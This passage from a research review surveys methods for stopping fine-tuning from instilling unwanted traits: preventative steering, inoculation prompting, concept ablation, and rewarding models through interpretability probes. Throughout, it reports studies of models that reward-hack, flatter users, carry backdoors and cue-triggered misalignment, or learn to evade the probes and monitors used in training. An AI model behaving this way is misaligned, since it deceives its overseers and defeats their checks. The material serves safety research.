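Accounts of the method differ on how the weights respond. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model no longer needs to shift along the direction to fit the data. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the weights shift away from the trait to compensate. In the supplied-term model, the weights don't need to shift along the direction when *c* is 1, and they shift away from the trait when *c* is larger.

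In practice, the supply seems to be insufficient. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that demonstrate sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, this raised the trait scores from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. The table gives the scores after training with the strongest steering they tried, α = 3.

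| Model | Sycophancy (%) | Hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 |

Only the Llama model's sycophancy fell by more than half. One vector at one layer may supply only part of what training on the data rewards. That would be unsurprising for hallucination, since a general inclination to make things up doesn't determine which false answer comes next.

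The steering also changed how often models complied with harmful requests, though it wasn't aimed at that. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on hallucinations complied with 72.3 per cent without steering and 4.4 per cent with it. Tang and colleagues suspect that much of this drop undid damage from the data, because training on hallucinations seemed to weaken the models' refusals. Steering raised the rate from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent for the Llama model trained on sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single run, which makes the small rise in Llama's rate hard to interpret.

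Kaczér and colleagues got better results against emergent misalignment itself. Preventative steering worked very well in ordinary fine-tuning and kept the answers coherent, but it also interfered with learning the narrow habit. In reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, adding the evil vector could stop the model from learning the task at all. This is probably because a model steered towards evil rarely produces answers that earn one.

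### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting supplies the concept in words. To use it on the pirate sums, the developer would put "You always talk like a pirate" in front of every training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the sentence out at deployment.

Tan and colleagues ran almost this experiment on GPT-4.1. They rewrote the answers to simple maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they added a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in normal type. The separation wasn't perfect in GPT-4.1, because the Spanish prompt also weakened how well it learned to use capitals. This didn't happen in a Qwen model.

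They used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. This nearly eliminated the effect for insecure code, for examples of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test), and for the unpopular tastes. The models still showed the narrow habits without the prompt. Kaczér and colleagues found that the method worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters but less well on one with 7 billion, and that it also interfered with the narrow habits.

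If the prompt works by supplying the trait, its meaning should matter. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt mentioning subtle errors in the code prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt without that mention did not. They also taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. A similar experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect.

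Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of data:

- **Reward hacking.** They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming answers that simply returned the value the visible test expected. With two of their four prompts, such as one asking for code that passes only the given test, the model ended up writing more correct programs than before training.
- **False cues.** They trained a Llama model on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that this false cue had cost.
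- **Sycophancy.** They trained a small Gemma model on maths conversations in which the user was always right. Most prompts that asserted the user was right made the model less likely to accept wrong answers later.
- **Toxicity.** They trained a Qwen model on persuasive but abusive replies from an online forum. Four of five prompts made its own replies less abusive than adding a safety instruction only at test time.

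Prompts that drew more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model usually protected better, as the formula predicts. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. Wording could still matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

The best-known practical use of inoculation prompting is at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly, and that telling them during training that hacking was acceptable cut this misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the source for these facts, notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated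 their models without the training prompt, so the reduction doesn't show how the models behave when the prompt is present.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) took what looks like the opposite approach. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, deletes the unwanted direction *d* (scaled to length one) from the activations at every step of training:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

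The developer stops doing this at deployment. McGrath's essay for Goodfire lists the method among its inspirations, even though it resembles the gradient projection that the same essay rejects.

Backpropagation also passes through the deletion, so the earlier layers receive no gradient along *d*, just as with projection. But deletion prevents later layers from reading anything along *d*, which projection allows, so moving the activations along *d* at that layer no longer lowers the loss. The method therefore removes the training benefit of one route but not of the others. If learning the concept itself lowers the loss, as it does with pirate text, the two-route model predicts that *v* will still grow to 1.

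Emergent misalignment is different, because training rewards insecure code and the bad character is only one way to produce it. Let *u* now stand for the general character and *v* for a narrow coding habit, and suppose that the network learns *u* 20 times faster. Ordinary training gives 0.95 of the character and 0.05 of the habit. Deleting the character's direction makes the habit grow to 1. Gradient descent still fits the data despite the block, but here it does so by learning the narrow habit, which is what the developer wanted. Soligo and colleagues claim that general misalignment is the easier solution, which suggests that a similar alternative is available in real networks.

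The other possible explanation is that training was too short, and the network would have developed the bad character by another route if training had continued. The two explanations make different predictions about the narrow habit. With the same rates, the habit has reached only about a tenth of its full strength after 20 steps, so if training had stopped too early, the model should also be bad at the narrow task. If a model has fully learned the task and still behaves well elsewhere, too little time on the task can't be the reason, although a third, slower route to the bad character might still appear later. The clearest test would be to continue training well past that point and keep measuring the model's general behaviour.

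But the method doesn't always work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested it on biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. At every training step, the researchers removed a projection from the middle layer's activations. The biases shrank modestly, but substantial bias remained in every model. We would expect this if the unwanted property itself helps the model fit the data, or if intervening at one layer leaves too many other routes for learning it.

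### The trait may return on cue

A network can also fit inoculated data by learning to show the trait only when prompted to, a possibility the supplied-term model leaves out. The trait then disappears from ordinary tests but returns when something in a conversation resembles the training prompt.

Wichers and colleagues' results with Qwen 2 fit this description. None of their prompts made the untrained model hack the tests, so the prompts supplied none of the hacking at first, but they still protected the model. Under the formula, that can happen only if *k* is below 1, meaning that some of the hacking stayed tied to the prompt. Consistent with that, the inoculated model hacked about as much as an uninoculated one when asked to hack.

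Dubiński and colleagues looked for such cues systematically. They found what they call conditional misalignment with several methods of changing what the data teach. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% | Coding context |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
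| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, users request insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% | Mention of a class |

The last row is a natural form of inoculation, because the request provides an innocent reason for the bad code. Betley and colleagues had reported no broad misalignment after training on the same data. But the cue doesn't work on every model. When given the cue, GPT-4o trained on these data gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time.

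With deliberate inoculation, the cues that triggered misalignment were harder to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, and the model later gave misaligned answers when told that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model did not do so when given the same instruction. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers when a question used the same formatting instruction as the 90 examples.

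They then inoculated the model with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler in at most 1 per cent of answers. But with the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 per cent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only prompts with very similar wording brought the persona back.

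Inoculation can still be useful. In most of the tests, it reduced bad behaviour in ordinary conversation, and many users will never produce a cue. The cues also have less effect when the prompt explains the training data better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for false answers. Under the same prompt after training, 21.6 per cent of its responses to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the latter case, slightly altered prompts no longer had any effect.

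The supplied-term model accounts for this improvement. A model's own answers under a prompt are close to what the prompt already elicits, so *c* is near 1 and little remains to learn. Written reasoning that gives an innocent motive can help in a similar way. When DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers with their reasoning, the rate under the original prompt was 3.1 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent when it was trained on the same answers alone.

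Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may be why its results look better. But one of the other models that Dubiński and colleagues tried barely improved when trained on its own answers, and they didn't test reinforcement learning or preventative steering. Preventative steering adds a vector that matches no phrase in the training text, so users might be less likely to trigger the trait by accident, but a prompt that moves the activations in a similar direction could still trigger it.

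### The developer has to name the trait

A developer can supply only a trait that someone has thought of. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and it applies equally to the two methods that need a direction.

A rough description is sometimes enough, but it has to cover the right behaviour. The "malicious, evil" prompt protected against the effects of training on recorder solos, even though the solos are not malicious or evil. Tan and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a secret marker that made the model misaligned whenever it appeared in a request. The plain "malicious, evil" prompt didn't prevent this, but a prompt that described an assistant as evil only when "an unusual token" appeared did, without identifying the marker. In the sycophancy experiments of Wichers and colleagues, training with prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but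 it still agreed with their mistakes.

Kaczér and colleagues offer an alternative for a developer who has misaligned models but no good description of what is wrong with them. They add ordinary examples to the training data and choose the ones that misaligned models predict unusually badly:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) ÷ (loss of aligned model + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. Examples with a high score make the bad character costly, so the combined data reward it less. The misaligned models came from other datasets, so nobody had to know in advance what was wrong with the new one. After filtering out refusals, which had made the models incoherent, Kaczér and colleagues rated this the best method in their comparison. It is still a way of mixing good data with bad, though, and Dubiński and colleagues found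 that simpler mixtures can hide misalignment behind a cue.

McGrath proposes looking at what each example would teach before deciding how to intervene. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he calls inoculation prompting open-loop control, because the developer fixes the prompt in advance and applies it to whatever data arrive. A prompt that permits reward hacking doesn't help if an example teaches something else. Closed-loop control would use the gradient to infer what an example is likely to teach, as in McGrath's list of features for the pirate text, and choose the intervention accordingly. The developer would then not have to list every trait beforehand, but only if the method detects the traits that matter.

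### Training without the support

The supplied term can weaken during training even while the instruction stays in place. In preliminary experiments on reward hacking and abusive replies, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation protected less well in longer training. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's understanding of the instruction. In the supplied-term model, *c* would start near 1 and shrink, and the network would learn the remainder. Their reward-hacking runs lasted only about 50 to 200 steps, so the weakening could matter a great deal in a long run. They suggest mixing in data that keep the model good at following instructions.

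A later developer may also train on similar data without any support. The loss then returns to ½(1 − *u* − *v*)², and so does the full reward. With *c* = 1 in the earlier training and a learning rate of 0.1, the concept reaches 0.89 after ten steps, exactly as it would in a network that had never seen the data. With *c* = 1.2, the network starts at −0.2 and reaches 0.87, a delay of less than one step. Reshaping can avoid leaving a remnant, but it gives the weights almost no resistance of their own. A real inoculated model might even relearn faster than a new one, because it may already show the trait when prompted.

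The closest experimental evidence concerns a different defence, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Soligo and colleagues prevented emergent misalignment with this penalty, and Kaczér and colleagues report that very little training without it brought the misalignment back. The comparison is imperfect, because the penalty restrains the model while the data still push it towards the trait, whereas supplying the trait during training removes that push. In both cases, though, the protection is in the training setup and not in the weights, so anyone who later trains on data with the same unwanted lesson has to recognise it and restore the penalty or the supplied trait.

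## Using a reading of the network's internal state as a training signal

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering work only if the developer can supply the unwanted trait during training, and preventative steering did this poorly for hallucination. A developer could instead check every claim a model makes and reward the true ones, but this takes a lot of work. The network's activations may provide an easier signal. If they differ between claims the model has made up and claims it has good grounds for, a probe can detect the difference, and the developer can train on the probe's score.

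### Gradients through a probe and scores from a frozen copy

Suppose a linear probe gives the score *w* · *h*, where *h* is the network's activations and *w* is the direction that the probe relies on. A high score means that a claim is probably made up. The most direct way to train on the score is to add it to the loss and let backpropagation run through the probe:

loss = ordinary loss + λ(*w* · *h*)

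The gradient of the added term with respect to the activations is λ*w*, so every step pushes the activations away from *w*. This lowers the score whether or not the model still makes things up. Making things up less often would also lower the score, but that requires changes in many parts of the network, while shifting the activations off one direction requires only a small change. As with gradient projection, the pressure applies to one representation of the concept, and the network can still use others. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath called this design an "extremely bad idea".

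He and his colleagues use the score as a reward instead. The network in training, called the student, writes a text *y*. A frozen copy of the original model then processes the same text, and the probe runs on the copy's activations. Reinforcement learning changes the student by

change in weights ∝ reward(*y*) × gradient of log *p*(*y*)

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the student gave to the text. The student's own activations don't appear in the reward. If the student moves the concept to another direction but writes the same text, the reward stays the same, so the student can earn more only by writing something different. The signal is also much coarser, with one number for a stretch of text instead of a separate push on every coordinate at every token.

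The student might still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly. Models can learn to evade detectors used in their training, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports this for some early probes.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

The main test of the frozen-copy design comes from Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google with 12 billion parameters. They used a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to see whether each one was supported. The team then trained probes on the frozen model's activations to imitate Gemini's judgements. Training the student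 took four steps:

1. **Find.** One probe marks each factual claim in the student's answer, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
2. **Respond.** If the probability is high, the student gets a prompt, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. **Score.** The frozen copy processes the response, and another probe estimates the probability that it has dealt with the error. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, because a correction must also supply a true claim.
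4. **Update.** The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of how legible and how relevant the response is. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the student's weights.

The reward therefore depended on how well the student repaired its errors, not on the second probe's score, so making that probe miss a hallucination didn't directly increase the reward.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. The team also tested the probes by generating 256 responses to each hallucination and picking one. Picks based on the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picks based on Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about response quality that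 its written ratings didn't reflect.

### What the 58 per cent measures

With the probes running and the best of 32 responses chosen each time, the trained model produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
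| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve errors already made | 13 |

Running the trained model without the probes would give only the first 10 points. The largest part comes from interrupting the answer. McGrath explains that an error corrected early can't lead to further errors, and that the model also becomes more careful by following the example of its own corrections.

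Much of this reduction requires no training. The original Gemma, with the same detector and with its own corrections inserted, reduced hallucinations by about 31 per cent. Training and choosing among 32 responses together added about 27 percentage points. The detector detected only 56 per cent of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22 per cent and properly retracted 36 per cent.

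The 10 points are still a real change in the weights. The model didn't get them by making fewer claims, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Inserting corrections into the answers, by contrast, lowered the number to 59.1. Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 50.9 per cent of 1,000 pairs. Most benchmark scores moved by less than a point, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

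### Whether the probes still worked

McGrath writes in an essay for Goodfire that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that, surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. Prasad and colleagues took the probes that had supplied the reward, ran them on the student's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, and used them to choose among 32 responses. The chosen responses fixed or retracted errors about as often as before, though the comparison used a single random seed.

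This is less surprising than it sounds, because the frozen copy had removed any direct reward for changing the student's activations. The greater danger is text that scores well on the frozen copy and is still wrong. To check for this, the team had Gemini compare the claims against the web. That test is much better than running the probes again because it doesn't depend on Gemma's activations. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so any consistent mistake it made would affect both the training and the test. Prasad and colleagues also audited the labels by hand.

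They conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the student than evading the probes, and they acknowledge that more training might change this. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that when the team pushed the training too hard, the model's text became incoherent, and they stopped. He said they had never seen the reward probe fail before that point. The experiment can't show whether a model that stayed coherent for longer would eventually have learned to evade the probe.

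McGrath said he wasn't making a general claim, and that developers shouldn't use the technique on a frontier model given what is currently known. He would first want auditing games, in which investigators look for a known flaw in a model, to show that the training hadn't made flaws harder to find. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, advised against using the technique to make a model less deceptive. Deception is harder to check than hallucination, where researchers can look up the answer.

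### Why critics want to keep interpretability out of training

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed that developers treat interpretability as a test set, keeping its tools out of training and using them to examine the finished model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or on the tools for examining that process. He argues that people need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving.

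The same objection applies to Goodfire's wider plan to choose which parts of each gradient a model learns from. According to a reply in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), the plan would avoid the problem only if the developer could correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, the training pressure would shift to the parts that nobody understands.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), an essay by the pseudonymous williawa, argues that the amount of damage depends on the design. Reinforcement learning strengthens some of the things a model already does. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacking. Most of the other 16 will have passed because they are honest, so training mainly strengthens honesty.

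The same example shows what worries the critics. Suppose 15 of the 16 unflagged answers are honest and one is a hack that the probe missed. If all 16 earn the same reward and the flagged kind disappears, the hacks fall from 17 in 32 to 1 in 16. That's a large improvement, but the probe now flags nothing, and every remaining hack is of a kind it can't detect. If hacking also earns a higher score on the task, the missed kind earns more than honest work does, and its share grows with every training step.

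This last condition is the continuing reward that defeats gradient projection. The hallucination experiment had no obvious equivalent, since no part of the reward favoured false claims. Balsam suggested a competing incentive could change the result, such as pressure to give the user some kind of answer. McGrath agreed this would be a good experiment, and added that human raters like confident answers and can't always check them.

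Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, but his essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends a design modelled on the human brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. An interpretability tool would examine the beliefs, and the reward based on its readings would change only the desires, so training would put no direct pressure on what the tool examines. Byrnes later added a correction saying that if the system happened to deceive in a way the tool missed, the reward would still make it do so more often. Language models lack the separation his design needs. A commenter on the essay suggests gradient routing as a way to create it, but says it isn't clear whether a competitive model could have such separate parameters.

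### Whether internals are a special case

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and he sees no basic reason to allow behaviour as a measure but forbid activations. Activations might also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew it was being watched. He doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust. He argues only that someone should find out how much damage the technique does, not that developers should use it on frontier models.

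The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts the parallel with behaviour but draws the opposite conclusion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that he objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

A commenter on Nanda's essay gives a better reason for treating internals differently. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. But if training on the activations makes the warning signs disappear, the developer has no deeper level to check. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many tools, and that training against one of them may leave the others working.

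### Separate tools for training and testing

In an essay for Goodfire, McGrath proposes a similar approach, with one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, and he suggests sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before release, so the testing tools can use more compute. These could include activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) or automated investigators with plenty of time.

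The split helps only if the two sets miss different things. In the example of the 16 answers, a second tool that independently catches 90 per cent of hacks would probably catch the remaining hack. If it relies on the same feature of the activations as the training probe, it will miss it. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He has more hope for activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships.

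*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) separates, on a small scale, the training signal from the measure used to check the result. It trains with a probe that detects whether a hint in the prompt influenced a model's answer, and uses a separate measure to check that the improvement isn't an artefact of the probe. The separation is incomplete because the probe was trained on labels based on how the hint changed the model's output probabilities.

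Developers could also keep updating the probe during training, so that moving the activations doesn't avoid detection for long. Nanda worried that this would eventually produce models that no probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the approach with a loss that pushed activations towards the desired side of the probe's boundary. Honesty improved on the MASK benchmark, and a newly trained probe could still detect the target property about as well as in the original model. The result held in both of the paper's case studies, which is evidence against a blanket ban on training activations through a probe and against the idea that such training must always fail. But a new probe needs labelled examples, and its success doesn't show that a developer could find a kind of dishonesty that nobody had labelled.

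Developers also have to make sure the testing tools actually stay out of training. In the related case of written reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in 2026 that developers prefer not to train a model's chain of thought to "look nice". Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of Claude models to the training signal anyway. One error affected both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

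In *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, Knight Lee proposes relying on the order of training instead. Developers would train on interpretability tools last and would not train new abilities during or after that stage, because Lee expects training for new abilities to bring the bad behaviour back in a less visible form. They would run safety evaluations on the model from before this stage and trust the final model no more than the earlier one. This would protect the evaluations from the probe training, but developers would have no trusted test of the model that people actually use.

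## What a science of representation would have to supply

Probes, projections and steering vectors all depend on a guess about how a network represents a concept, and further training can make a good guess wrong. A science of representation would let researchers predict how the representation will change. Suppose a developer has suppressed a model's concept of pirates and is about to resume training. A researcher first writes down where in the network the concept will reappear and in what form. The developer then trains the model until it talks like a pirate again, and the researcher compares the prediction with the result.

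The forecast has to be more accurate than simply guessing that a concept returns to where it was. That guess would have been right in the small networks of Kodama and colleagues after erasure by gradient ascent, which barely changed the clause's weights. It would have been wrong for the model that Lo and colleagues pruned and retrained, because the concept had moved to other layers.

To predict whether a network will relearn a suppressed concept, researchers have to know what kind of thing in the network represents a concept, and they need tools that cover enough of the network to find it. They also need a rule for deciding whether a concept that reappears is the same one, and a way to track it as training changes the weights.

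### Directions and curves

The simplest view, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept is a direction in the activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide this hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a line, and that a network's activations are a sum of a few such representations. They dispute only the first.

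Some representations that look two-dimensional do split into lines. A network could represent places with one direction for latitude and another for longitude, since knowing one tells you little about the other. The days of the week don't split in this way. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations for the day names lie roughly in a plane, in calendar order around a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at angle zero, the day *n* places later is at

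(cos(360° × *n*/7), sin(360° × *n*/7))

and the two coordinates depend on each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0.

Engels and colleagues also checked that the models use the circle. Of 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in the activations to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 questions correctly, so finding the shape in a network doesn't prove that it can calculate with the shape.

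The table shows what three simple edits do to an ideal circle. The "Monday feature" responds only when the first coordinate is above 0.7, which is true of Monday alone.

| Day | Original position | Monday feature switched off | Monday's direction deleted | Step from Monday to Tuesday added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | (0.62, 0.78) | (0, 0.78) | (0.25, 1.56) |
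| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (0, 0.43) | (−1.28, 1.22) |

If a network represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, switching off the Monday feature leaves Tuesday where it was. Deleting the whole Monday direction moves Tuesday to 78 per cent of its original distance from the centre and Sunday to the same distance on the opposite side, so the two are still easy to tell apart. Adding the vector that moves Monday to Tuesday pushes Thursday off the circle and slightly back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward by one requires rotating the whole plane, which no single added vector can do.

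McGrath gave this as a reason to care about geometry in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution. A developer who wants to change a model's behavior for every day of the week gains little by adjusting it for Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to appear in the training data.

If training restores Monday after an edit that removed only Monday, the circle also suggests that it might return to the gap between Sunday and Tuesday, because calendar arithmetic still requires a day there. This is a guess, but one could test it in a small model.

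### Why sparse autoencoders break curves into pieces

Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses on an input. Feature activations can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs at least three directions to cover a plane, and most points then require two features at once. With seven directions, one for each day of the week, each day requires only one feature. The penalty therefore favours seven separate features over three shared ones.

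Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied when this happens. ("Manifold" is their word for a curved, low-dimensional structure, though they leave open whether real representations satisfy the mathematical definition.) They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features describes the whole curve, and the same group is active everywhere on it.
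- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group describes the curve.

Researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four features per input. With fewer, it broke the shapes into fragments, and with more, it diluted them.

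Researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, describing a curve took far more features than the curve has dimensions, a pattern called dilution. Among the features that represented years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. McGrath describes the same pattern for numbers, which some networks arrange along a helix. A feature for "about five" responds a little to three, more to four, most to five and less to six. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares such features to the blind men who each touched a different part of an elephant.

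This helps explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, since pushing along one patch of a curve takes the activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features. They record whether each feature is on (*s* = 1) or off (*s* = −1) for each input, and fit a model borrowed from physics in which

probability of a pattern ∝ exp( Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ )

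The *h* terms account for how often each feature is on. *J* is positive for two features that tend to be on together and negative for two that exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests the two features belong to the same group. For instance, a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature exclude each other because both describe the day of the week.

The couplings cleanly separated the features for colours, days and temperature, while comparing the features' directions did not. That comparison used only three features for each concept. The method also found a group of features nobody had been looking for, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

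### Whether the space between the days means anything

Researchers usually fit a curve through a few observed points. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", but the stretches between the points may have no meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this possibility in *Spokes, not a Ring*, using the days of the week, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

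In one experiment, researchers moved the activations around the ring in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect near the output. The effect changed little near each day's position on the ring but rose quickly between days, as if the model were switching from one day to the next. An earlier experiment found a smooth change, but it moved the activations at a late layer, where they feed almost directly into the choice of word.

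The gaps between days on the ring might encode the time of day, but the evidence for this is weak. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activations towards Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too. The shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, though, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activations halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

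Uncertainty between two days didn't put activations in the gaps between spokes either. When a prompt described a flight that usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activations mostly stayed close to one day's spoke and moved inwards along it. In ordinary web text, different contexts moved the activations a long way, but mainly shifted all seven days together.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states in a circle, so a suppressed day would not come back as a point on a continuous curve. They acknowledge that part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names, and that a concept with continuous values, such as colour, might behave differently. The order of the days still matters, since Engels and colleagues showed that models calculate with it. A forecast that gave only a suppressed day's absolute position would be wrong in most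 contexts, so it would be safer to forecast its position relative to the other days.

### Taking the weights apart

Gradient descent changes weights, so a forecast about relearning should eventually cover weights as well as activations. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (2025) compares studying only activations to studying a running program's variables without reading its source code. It also points out that larger sparse autoencoders keep finding finer features instead of settling on one set.

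Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights themselves into pieces with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

1. **Split.** Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, plus a remainder Δ. Each piece measures the activations along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*.
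2. **Rate.** Train a second network to give every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each token, where 0 means that deleting the piece should make no difference.
3. **Attack.** Multiply every piece by a number between its *g* and 1, and penalise any change in the model's predictions. Some of these numbers are random. Gradient ascent chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
4. **Simplify.** Penalise high importance, so that few pieces matter for any one token, and add a penalty for pieces that matter too often. Another penalty keeps Δ small.

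Training applies all these penalties together. A piece with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while the attack can set a piece with an importance of 0 to any strength from zero to full.

The attack exposes pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both could pass as unimportant under a less strict test. But the attack can delete just one, so the method has to rate both as important.

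It also makes the method less likely to split a real mechanism into many narrow copies. If only the copy that fits the current input had a high rating, the attack could leave the others on, and the output would be too large.

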